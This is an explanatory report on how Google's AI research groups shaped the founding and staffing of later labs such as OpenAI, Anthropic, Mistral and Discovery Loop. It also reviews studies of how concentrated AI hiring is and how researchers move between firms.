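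Google merged Brain with DeepMind that spring, and the restrictions continued. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers with strategic value. Researchers found it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products or reveal commercially useful methods. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could still contribute to the wider field.

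Researchers also lost some control over chips. Shazeer told Patel that everyone at Google Brain had started with one credit of computing time and could pool it with colleagues, which the two compared to a universal basic income. Gemini's leaders assigned most chips themselves. Shazeer thought this system encouraged people to work together and stopped five groups from building the same thing. It also gave each group a reason to insist that its project was going well, since admitting failure meant losing chips.

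By August 2026 the complaints had reversed. Nolan (2026) spoke to three current and two former DeepMind employees for the Fortune article *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. They attributed the recent departures to aggressive offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, sinking morale, and the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. One former engineer said people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

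Within about a year, DeepMind had reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Some went to Gemini projects and others to subjects such as genomics and nuclear fusion. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026. Dean left in August with three senior colleagues to found a start-up, Discovery Loop.

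Five people are a small sample, and three of them had not left, so they were explaining other people's decisions. They also came from a different workforce than the people who left in 2021, who were mainly engineers and researchers at Google Brain in California, some of them impatient to launch products. DeepMind had attracted scientists who wanted to spend years on problems such as Go and protein folding. A company that moves from publishing freely to releasing products quickly will satisfy some of the first group and annoy the second. Only the annoyed ones leave and give interviews about it, so the complaints of those who leave can reverse even if the typical employee's views have not changed.

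The public record explains little about Shazeer's third departure, in June 2026. In his farewell post, he said that the decision was hard and that he was proud of the team, but gave no reason. Huxiu's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026) blames months of reviews by Google's safety, legal, search and cloud departments, as well as restrictions on what he could say on an internal forum. The outlet names no source for this interpretation, which closely resembles the familiar account of his 2021 departure. Shazeer has tended to speak more favorably of Google in public while working there. After his return in 2024, he told Fast Company that Google had the world's most brilliant researchers and "excellent, good-hearted leaders".

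### What the two periods have in common

In both periods, researchers at Google had limited control over their work. In 2021 they could not decide whether the public would use it, and in 2026 they had less say over what they worked on and when they could publish it. This is a common cause of the departures, but a weak one, because the same is true of most employees of most large companies, including Google's rivals. Jerry Tworek, for example, joined OpenAI when it had about 30 employees and left in 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he wanted to do risky fundamental research that was no longer possible at a company that prioritized measures such as user growth.

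Where people went is also evidence against the idea that they left DeepMind mainly to escape product work. Nolan reports that 60% of those who left in the year to August 2026 joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which are all racing to sell their own products. Employee shares explain the moves more easily. Axios noted in June that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for a stock market listing, which could bring their employees larger gains than a company that is already public can offer.

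Klepper and Thompson's theory can explain this if we pay as much attention to what people give up by leaving as to the disagreement. In the example above, the engineer had to give up 15 to start a company, so only a serious disagreement was worth acting on. When investors are competing to fund anyone from Google Brain, or a rival is offering valuable shares, an employee gives up little by leaving and may even gain. A small annoyance is then enough, and some people will leave without one. Ilya Sutskever left Google Brain to help found OpenAI in 2015. He told Haikara, in *This U of T alum is leading AI research*, that the decision was extremely difficult because he had been "very happy" there and would have taken no risk by staying.

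## How did Google's history shape the labs founded later?

Google hired Ilya Sutskever in 2013 by buying his three-person company. He left in 2015 to help start OpenAI, whose founders wanted a rival to Google, and in 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers started Anthropic. Labs founded later were connected to Google in very different ways. A new lab might employ people who had worked at Google, use ideas that Google had published, or depend on Google's money and chips. It might also exist because its founders did not want Google to control AI.

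### Google buys two teams, 2011 to 2014

Google Brain began in 2011 as a small project run by Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado of Google and Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor. They thought neural networks, then unfashionable, would work much better if they were much bigger. In 2012 the group used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on ten million still images from YouTube. Part of the network came to respond to cats, although the researchers hadn't labeled any of the images. Quoc Le, one of Ng's doctoral students, was the study's first author.

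Later that year a team with far less equipment produced a more useful result. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever, trained a network on two graphics cards made for computer games. They entered it in ImageNet, a contest to identify the objects in photographs, and got an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The three formed a company, DNNresearch, and Google bought it in March 2013. The Next Web's *Google acquires Canadian neural networks startup DNNresearch* (2013) identified no product or service in the deal, only the three researchers. Google did not disclose the price, but the journalist Cade Metz later described an auction that ended at $44 million, in which Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu also bid.

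Google's computers helped attract Hinton and the two other researchers. Peter Norvig, one of Google's research directors, told MIT Technology Review in 2014 that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to "run models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's". The investment in Google Brain therefore helped Google hire the three researchers, but it can't explain their ability, because they had already won the contest that made Google want them.

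DeepMind could offer only its own shares in that auction and soon dropped out. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded it in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI, an expensive aim for a company with almost no revenue. Google bought it in January 2014 for about $500 million. *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), an announcement by USI, the Swiss university where Legg took his doctorate, says analysts believed that Google had offered better terms than Facebook. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, argues that Hassabis understood how much the race would cost. The sale gave DeepMind a rich parent company, which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

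### "Someone other than Google"

Google now owned two of the world's strongest deep learning groups, and this worried Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could probably not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology on the world's behalf, and thought it could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange is in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a selection of court documents.

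Musk gave a more dramatic account in court in April 2026. He said that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The emails support the worry about Google much better than they support the story of the insult. Altman made the proposal, and his message mentions neither Page nor a quarrel, though the quarrel may well explain why Musk was willing to listen.

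Musk kept comparing OpenAI with Google in later emails, which are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In November 2015 he told Greg Brockman, another founder, to announce much more than the planned $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". They announced $1 billion, but the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024) in its first public reply to his lawsuit. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

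The other founders had concerns besides Google. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". Brockman hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group, working with everyone. Opposition to Google was also useful for recruitment, as was openness. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI might eventually stop sharing its science, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes".

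By September 2017, the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted control of it. Sutskever and Brockman raised the same objection to him that the founders had raised to Google. They reminded him that he feared Hassabis could create a dictatorship through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. They said they shared this fear, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. He left OpenAI the following February.

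These messages are better evidence of what the founders intended than anything they said at the trial, because the founders wrote them privately and before the dispute. But the messages are not a random sample, since OpenAI published some to embarrass Musk, and Musk's lawyers put others into court filings to embarrass OpenAI.

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury ruled only on the time limit, not on his accusations (The Decoder, 2026). Musk announced an appeal, which the judge suggested would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and much evidence supported the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026).

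### How OpenAI recruited Sutskever

OpenAI's first offers to researchers were for $175,000 a year, plus a small share in the start-ups that Y Combinator backed. On 11 December 2015, the day of the public launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers" and wanted to raise all the salaries at once. According to Brockman, OpenAI added $100,000 to each salary the next day and asked the founding team to promise personally to ignore any counteroffer.

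Sutskever testified in May 2026 that Google had offered him $6 million a year to stay, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits. That is about 22 times the OpenAI salary of most of the founding team, although Brockman listed Sutskever as a special case and his terms may have been better. His OpenAI shares are now worth about $7 billion, but he could hardly have planned for that in 2015, when OpenAI was a non-profit and had no shares to give, so money is a poor explanation of his move.

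Musk and Brockman disagree about who persuaded Sutskever. Musk told the court that he recruited Sutskever while Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, repeatedly tried to keep him, and that Page never spoke to Musk again, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Brockman testified that Sutskever kept agreeing and then wavering, and that Brockman got the final yes by text message at the last minute, Local News Matters reported. On the day of the launch, Musk wrote to ask Altman whether Sutskever had come back with "a solid yes". At 12:15, with the announcement due at 1:30, Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. Musk was plainly not handling the last conversation, but he may have done a good deal of the persuading before it.

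Unlike most of OpenAI's first researchers, Sutskever left a permanent research job at Google. Most of the others came from universities or other companies, and Google or Facebook had been trying to hire some of them. According to Brockman's notes on pay in *OpenAI Email Archives*, DeepMind had offered "John", evidently John Schulman, $250,000 a year, and Facebook had made "Wojciech", evidently Wojciech Zaremba, a verbal offer of about $1.25 million. OpenAI recruited Ian Goodfellow from Google Brain a few months later, but he went back within about a year.

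### From a shortage of ideas to a shortage of chips

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AGI yet because the key ideas were missing. He wrote that "powerful ideas are produced by top people" and that big computer clusters mattered less. If that was right, OpenAI could beat Google by hiring well.

He had changed his mind by 12 June 2017, which happened to be the day the transformer paper appeared online. He wrote in an update to Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He explained that in earlier years, a company with a huge cluster could run more experiments than a university but could not run any single one much faster. Engineers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, and a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

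A month later, Sutskever compared the two companies' equipment in an email. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips, and said DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. OpenAI had 600. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to show why it had to change its structure. Sutskever had left Google a year and a half earlier and was asking for a bigger budget, so his figure for Brain may be too high. Even if it was ten times too high, Brain would still have had about 17 times as many chips as OpenAI.

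The shortage pushed OpenAI towards Microsoft, another incumbent. In 2016 Microsoft had offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's cloud service. Musk replied that this made him "feel nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the condition. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. At the trial OpenAI's lawyers said the restructuring had been necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. That argument suited OpenAI's defence, but it also appears in the 2017 emails, written years before the lawsuit. Google's lead in compute is therefore one reason OpenAI became the kind of company it is now.

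### What OpenAI took from Google's papers

The original transformer had one half that read a sentence and another that wrote its translation. OpenAI used only the writing half for GPT, which it published in June 2018. The researchers trained GPT to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books and then adjusted it for tasks such as answering questions. It had 117 million parameters, and training took a month on eight graphics chips, as many as Google had used for the original transformer.

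Google researchers had published most of the components of OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le had shown in 2015 that a network does better at a language task after first learning from a large amount of ordinary text. Earlier in 2018, a Google team that included Noam Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser had used only the half of the Transformer that generates text to compose articles in the style of Wikipedia. The GPT paper cites both. OpenAI combined these components, showed that one model could handle many tasks, and then kept making it larger. GPT-3, in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the first version, and OpenAI trained it on a cluster Microsoft had provided.

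Ideas also travelled back to Google. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles, and had acknowledged this in its papers.

### Anthropic and know-how from GPT-3

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020, and the group that followed him started Anthropic in 2021. Six of its founders had co-written the GPT-3 paper, which had 31 authors: Amodei, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Amodei has denied that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He says they had their own view of how to develop AI safely and saw little point in arguing with someone else's.

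OpenAI had learned about transformers mostly by reading, while Anthropic's founders had trained one of the largest themselves. Kaplan and McCandlish had also led a study of scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model will improve with more parameters, text and compute. The formulas were public, but only a few people had used them to plan a training run on the scale of GPT-3, and several of those people now worked for Anthropic.

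Google played an indirect part in Anthropic's history. Two of the founders, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, had worked at Google Brain before OpenAI, and Google later invested in Anthropic. The founders' disagreement was with OpenAI, however, so if opposition to a dominant lab helped create Anthropic in 2021, that lab was OpenAI rather than Google.

### Mistral and the spin-offs of 2024 to 2026

Arthur Mensch of DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix of Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch had worked on Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study which found that developers were making their models too big and training them on too little text. Its 70-billion-parameter model beat an earlier DeepMind model four times as large that had used about the same compute. At Meta, Lample and Lacroix had helped build Llama, which took the idea further by training fairly small models on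 even more text. Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had about 7 billion parameters and did better than a version of Llama 2 nearly twice as large. The founders were continuing their old employers' research programme, but both employers had published that research, so we can't tell from this case how much Mistral owed to the founders' own knowledge rather than to what anyone could have read.

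Two more companies came from DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left in 2024 to found Reflection AI. Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo with David Silver, who left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. Nolan reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion.

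Discovery Loop, which was announced on 5 August 2026, has the closest ties to Google. Its founders are Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Dean and Vinyals were the two remaining technical leads of Gemini, and both left on the day Google announced a new head of DeepMind. Constantin notes in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* (2026) that Vinyals had joined Google 13 years earlier after "a quick email exchange" with Dean, who had now recruited him away. The founders had come up with the idea only weeks before and had no staff or office. Google plans to invest, according to MediaPost's *DeepMind Chief Scientist Leaves To Start A Company Google Will Invest In* (2026).

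Le and Vinyals also connect Discovery Loop to the beginning of this history. In 2014 they and Sutskever, all then at Google, published a translation method in which one recurrent network processed a sentence and another produced its translation. The transformer replaced this approach three years later.

### Four kinds of influence

| Lab | People from Google | Published ideas | Money and compute | Opposition to Google |
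|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2015) | Sutskever; few of the other founders | Transformer and earlier language research | Donors, then Microsoft | Strong, especially for Musk |
| Anthropic (2021) | Amodei and Olah, before they joined OpenAI | Transformer, mostly by way of GPT-3 | Google invested later | Little; the founders had split from OpenAI |
| Mistral (2023) | Mensch, from DeepMind | Chinchilla; also Meta's Llama | Outside investors | Some; it offers a European alternative to American labs |
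| Reflection AI (2024) | Both founders, from DeepMind | Reinforcement learning | Outside investors | No clear sign |
| Ineffable Intelligence (2026) | Silver, from DeepMind | Reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion funding round | No clear sign |
| Discovery Loop (2026) | All four founders | The founders' own research at Google | Google plans to invest | None apparent |

Opposition to Google was strongest at OpenAI and had more or less disappeared by the time of Discovery Loop, in which Google is investing. Over the same period, the share of founders who came straight from Google rose. Most of OpenAI's founders had never held a permanent job at Google and set out to stop it from winning, while Discovery Loop consists of four of Google's most senior engineers. A family tree that connected Google to both labs with the same kind of line would hide this difference.

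Published ideas reached the most people but explain the least about who succeeded. Without the transformer there would have been no GPT-3 and probably no Anthropic. But thousands of other groups could read the transformer paper, and very few built a leading lab. The companies that did well must have had something the other readers lacked, such as experienced people or enough money for chips.

### Fairchild and the inheritance theory

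The usual comparison is with the early semiconductor industry. In 1957 eight employees left William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor and a notoriously difficult manager, and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of them, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, left Fairchild in 1968 to start Intel. Axios made this comparison with the transformer's authors in 2023, when the last of them was about to leave Google.

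Both groups had eight people, but the resemblance is otherwise loose. Shockley's employees left together and founded one company, whereas the transformer's authors left one or two at a time over six years and founded seven. Intel is closer to Anthropic, since the founders of both left a company that had itself been started in opposition to an older one. But Intel started with only about $2.5 million, perhaps $25 million in today's money, which is less than a fortieth of Ineffable Intelligence's first large round. A chip company in 1968 could buy its own equipment with a modest investment. An AI company that wants to train leading models usually has to rent or buy its chips from incumbents, so its founders may leave Google and still depend on Google or one of its competitors.

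Steven Klepper, whose work with Peter Thompson explains spin-offs as the result of disagreements, also traced the founders of hundreds of American car makers. He found that spin-offs tended to survive longer than other new entrants, and that those whose founders came from leading firms, such as Olds and Cadillac, did best. He found a similar pattern in semiconductors. Klepper argued that founders inherit knowledge from the good firms they have worked at, including how to organise production, whom to hire and which mistakes to avoid.

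Klepper's pattern is an average over hundreds of companies, most of them forgotten, whereas the AI labs that appear to fit it are a handful of famous ones. Accounts of where AI labs came from rarely include founders from Google who failed or quietly sold their companies. It is also too early to call some of these labs successes. Discovery Loop has no product, and Ineffable Intelligence's valuation partly reflects investors' confidence in Silver's record at DeepMind, so it can't also be evidence that working at DeepMind makes people successful.

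### Did Google train them, or only hire them?

A harder problem would remain even if the tree were complete, because the parent firm may have attracted people who were already able. Suppose able founders succeed 40% of the time and everyone else 10%, wherever they used to work. If three quarters of the people who leave a leading lab are able, compared with a quarter of those who leave an ordinary company, about 33% of the lab's spin-offs will succeed and about 18% of the ordinary company's. The lab's spin-offs do almost twice as well, although by assumption nobody learned anything there.

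Shockley's laboratory shows that this can happen. It never made a profit, so Noyce and Moore can't have learned how to succeed commercially there, but Shockley was superb at hiring. Klepper's theory fits Intel better, because Fairchild was an industry leader by the time Noyce and Moore left it.

Several of the most important people in Google's history also had established reputations before they arrived. Sutskever had won ImageNet. Goodfellow had invented generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, as a doctoral student in Montreal. Hassabis and Legg had built DeepMind before Google bought it. Schulman's case raises the most doubt about the tree. He turned DeepMind down and did his best-known work at OpenAI. If he had accepted that $250,000, the tree would now show him as someone Google had trained, and his talent would count as evidence of Google's influence.

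People may still have learned important skills at Google. Those most likely to have done so arrived with little experience, as Aidan Gomez did among the transformer's authors. He was an intern at Google and later co-founded Cohere. But Google selects its interns, so his later success may partly reflect ability he already had.

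## How concentrated is AI talent?

How concentrated AI talent is depends on who is counted. The broadest definitions include anyone whose job involves AI, such as a bank analyst who uses machine learning to detect fraud. Others include only people who have published AI research or patented an invention. The narrowest include only the researchers and engineers who train frontier models.

Zeki Data, a British company that sells information about technical workers, has defined AI talent both broadly and narrowly. In April 2025 it published a report on the "Top 800,000 Talent in AI", according to its *2025 State of AI Talent Report Reveals 10 Market Shifting Predictions* (2025). That September it picked out 2,000 people it thought would develop the next frontier models, according to The Mainstream's *Frontier AI Moneyball reveals a new generation of talent*. A few firms could easily employ most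 of the 2,000, but could hardly employ most of the 800,000.

Comparisons between countries also depend on the measure. The United States had 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors" in 2025, more than four times as many as second-placed India, according to ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026). But Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reported in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen by 89% since 2017. Relative to population, Switzerland and Singapore lead, with about 110 authors and inventors per 100,000 people.

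A country or company can have the most AI researchers while attracting few new ones. Most of the evidence about companies concerns moves between employers, which show who is winning the competition for staff in a given year but not who employs the most researchers.

### Job moves between listed companies

The largest study of these moves, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), uses the broad definition. It starts with about 535 million employment records from 58 countries, supplied by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, and counts a job as AI-related if its title or description contains at least one of 213 terms. The terms include "deep learning" and "reinforcement learning", but also "virtual reality", "semiconductor" and "logistic regression", a standard statistical method. Many of the people in the study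 have probably never worked on a large AI model.

The researchers recorded a move when someone left an AI job for a position at another company. Only the old job had to be in AI, so the count includes an AI engineer who became a sales manager elsewhere but excludes a physicist starting a first AI job. They used these moves to build a talent flow network, a map of firms linked by the workers who move between them, for every year from 2010 to 2022. They built separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, and left out moves between these markets.

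The networks include only companies listed on a stock market, so OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear. Subsidiaries are treated as part of their parent, so DeepMind counts as Alphabet. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). The study's method would miss those moves, as well as Noam Shazeer's departure from Google to found Character.AI. The study's findings are about large, established companies in the years before ChatGPT.

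Among those companies, AI hiring became more concentrated. Li and colleagues ranked all the firms that hired at least one AI worker in a given year. The top tenth hired 55.8% of the workers in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Over the same period, the Gini coefficient of AI hiring rose from 0.602 to 0.785.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when every firm hires the same number of people, to almost 1, when one firm out of many hires everybody. If five firms hire 1, 1, 1, 2 and 15 people, the average is 4, and two firms picked at random (possibly the same firm twice) differ by an average of 4.64 hires. Dividing 4.64 by twice the average, or 8, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.58, close to the study's figure for 2010. By the same arithmetic, the average difference between two firms in the study grew from about 1.2 times the average number of hires to about 1.6 times.

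Hiring for non-AI jobs was even more concentrated. The top tenth of firms hired about 83% of those workers throughout the period, and the Gini coefficient stayed near 0.885. AI hiring was moving towards the usual pattern among listed companies, in which a few very large employers do most of the hiring.

### How thin records can hide a giant

Part of the rise may reflect better records, since the early years had the least data. Based on the averages that Li and colleagues report, their networks contain about 207,000 AI job moves over 13 years, around 1% of all the job moves they recorded.

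Suppose one giant company hires 100 AI workers a year and 100 small firms hire one each. The true Gini coefficient is 0.49. If the records capture only 2% of these hires, they will show about two at the giant and one each at two of the small firms. The calculation includes only firms with at least one recorded hire, so the other 98 drop out and the measured coefficient is 0.17. As the records improve, hiring will appear to become more concentrated even if no company changes its behaviour.

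In Southeast Asia, hiring looked perfectly equal in 2010 because only eight firms had any recorded AI hires, and all eight had the same number. The small number of recorded AI moves also weakens the comparison with other jobs, for which the researchers had about 100 times as many.

The figures for 2022 are more reliable than the trend. In the United States that year, the 80% of hiring firms with the fewest AI arrivals received 14.6% of all AI arrivals, compared with 26.2% in Europe. In every sector, AI workers who left American companies were more likely than other departing workers to move into technology.

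### Does hiring lead to more hiring?

Li and colleagues tested whether firms that had already hired many AI workers found it easier to hire more. This pattern, called preferential attachment, is common in other networks. For example, a web page with many links pointing to it is easier to find, so it tends to attract more.

The researchers assumed that a firm's chance of making the next hire is proportional to kᵅ, where k is the number of AI workers it has hired since 2010. If the exponent α is 1, a firm with ten times as many past hires as another makes ten times as many new ones on average, and a leader's share stays the same on average. If α is above 1, the leader's share tends to grow.

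For AI workers in the United States, they estimated an exponent of 1.046, which means that a firm with ten times as many past AI hires attracts about eleven times as many new ones. For other workers the exponent was 0.965, so a firm with ten times as many past hires attracts about nine times as many new ones.

That is a modest advantage, though it would add up over many years. The advantage also doesn't show that past hiring caused later hiring. Google might attract AI researchers every year because it pays well and owns a lot of chips. It would then have many past hires and many new ones, even if no applicant cared who already worked there. Some statistical methods estimate both each firm's own attractiveness and the effect of its past hires, but Li and colleagues did not use them. They acknowledge that lasting differences in attractiveness or hiring capacity could produce the same pattern.

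### Turnover among the central firms

A small group of firms can take a growing share of workers even as the firms in the group change. To find out whether this was happening, Li and colleagues scored each firm with PageRank, the method Google's founders invented to rank web pages. In this version, each firm passes its score to the firms its workers leave for, in proportion to how many go to each. A firm scores highly if it hires many people from high-scoring firms.

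Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple had the highest scores in the United States in 2022. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were also in the top ten. In Europe, the consulting firms Accenture and Capgemini scored highest, followed by manufacturers including Airbus and Volkswagen.

The researchers defined each network's core as the top 10% of firms by PageRank and checked how many stayed there from one year to the next.

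| Market | Exponent for AI hiring | Exponent for other hiring | Core firms that stayed, AI | Core firms that stayed, other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.046 | 0.965 | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Europe | 1.035 | 0.960 | 66.9% | 91.0% |
| Southeast Asia | 1.239 | 0.972 | 32.0% | 79.8% |

In an average year, more than a quarter of the core firms in the American AI network left the core, compared with fewer than a tenth for other jobs. About 3.6% of American firms outside the AI core entered it each year, compared with 1.1% for other jobs. Li and colleagues conclude that other firms can displace those at the center of AI hiring.

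This conclusion is probably right, but the percentages exaggerate the turnover. The average firm in the AI networks received only about five AI workers a year, and most received fewer than that, since the giants pulled up the average. With numbers this small, a few extra hires can lift a firm into the core one year, and it may drop out the next without any real change in its standing. Retention was lowest in Southeast Asia, which also had the sparsest records.

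The core is also large, with about 225 American firms in 2022, so it could lose a quarter of its members every year while the same five companies stayed at the top. The turnover is good evidence that a mid-sized company can become an important AI employer, but we can't infer much from it about whether anyone can displace Alphabet.

### Are central firms worth more?

Li and colleagues also found that firms with better positions in the network tended to have higher enterprise value, roughly the market value of a company's shares plus its debts minus its cash. When a firm's PageRank score rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between firms, its enterprise value the following year was about 2.3% higher than otherwise expected. This estimate, based on 3,329 companies, accounts for each firm's assets, cash and number of employees, both in AI and in other jobs.

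The link with earnings was weaker, at about 1.3%, and could more easily be due to chance. In a smaller set of firms, controlling for each company's earlier value reduced the effect on enterprise value from 1.7% to 1.2%, which was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

The researchers then looked at 139 cases in which a firm's rank had jumped, and matched each firm with a similar one whose rank had not. The firms that jumped later became worth about 10% more than their matches, though the plausible range is from less than 1% to about 21%. The two groups' values had not been diverging before the jumps, which makes it less likely that the firms that jumped were already doing better.

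Even so, the results don't settle whether attracting AI workers makes a company more valuable. Suppose a car maker demonstrates a convincing self-driving prototype. Investors buy its shares, and engineers at well-known companies apply to work there. Its value and PageRank score both rise because of the prototype, though the new engineers may have contributed nothing yet. Matching firms on their past can't rule out good news that arrives at the same time as the jump. Li and colleagues accept that better business prospects could attract both workers and investors.

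Some separate evidence suggests that AI workers bring useful knowledge with them. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) analysed more than 460 million job records and the productivity of about 16,000 American companies. Firms became more productive when they hired AI workers from companies that had invested in AI, but the gains came from people who had worked at firms with few layers of management that developed products through quick experiments. Hires from other firms brought little benefit.

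If that is right, two companies with the same PageRank score could gain very different amounts from their hires. Both studies use Revelio's records, so they are not fully independent. Neither measures what happens when a researcher moves between frontier labs.

### Zeki's count of the leading labs

Zeki's August 2026 analysis focuses much more closely on the people who train frontier models. It covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, Nolan reported. Zeki left out managers, executives and interns, so the totals may not include some of the most famous departures, such as Jeff Dean's.

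Zeki calculated how many people each lab hired for each one who left in the same period. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

A lab's ratio of hires to departures depends partly on how fast it is growing, so a low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that employees are eager to leave. Suppose two labs each lose 10% of their staff in a year. One has 1,000 people and hires 200, so its ratio is 2. The other has 100 people and hires 160, so its ratio is 16. The second lab's ratio is higher only because it is growing faster. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%, compared with 27% at DeepMind,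 so growth explains some of the difference between their ratios.

DeepMind's starting figure may also be too high. Zeki's comparison begins in the quarter when Google merged Brain into DeepMind, which gave Brain's researchers a new employer on their public profiles even though they hadn't moved. If Zeki counted them as arrivals, the ratio of 12 partly reflects the merger. The ratio would still have fallen later, but by less than it appears.

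DeepMind appears to have gained specialists in large language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, although Zeki reported a net loss of expertise in these areas. Zeki based this on the share of leavers who specialised in them, 19.2%, compared with 15.6% of new arrivals. But two people arrived for each one who left, so about 31 specialists would have joined for every 19 who left. Specialists would still have made up a shrinking share of DeepMind's staff.

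### Looking for a second source

Zeki Data sells data that it says can predict which companies will innovate, so it has a commercial interest in striking results about hiring. Its predictions have a mixed record. In April 2025, Zeki forecast that "Google's talent concentration will set the stage of LLM [large language model] dominance". Sixteen months later, it reported that Google's main AI lab had lost much of its advantage in hiring.

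Zeki gets its data from public information, so it can miss people who have no online profile or are slow to update it. ThePrint noted that Stanford's AI Index also got its ranking of countries by AI authors and inventors from Zeki, so the index can't serve as an independent check.

The nearest independent evidence comes from the *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks more than 650 million people on its own data platform. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For moves from DeepMind to Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. More than a year later, Zeki also reported that DeepMind was losing people to Anthropic.

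SignalFire warned that DeepMind's larger size and many long-serving employees would explain some of this imbalance. If DeepMind had ten times Anthropic's staff, and 1% of each lab's employees moved to the other, ten people would go to Anthropic for each one who went to DeepMind. An 11-to-1 imbalance could then arise even if the two labs were almost equally good at keeping people.

SignalFire checked how many of the people each lab hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The figure was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Meta's figure may describe the whole company, because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. For this reason, SignalFire left Meta out of its comparison of frontier labs the following year.

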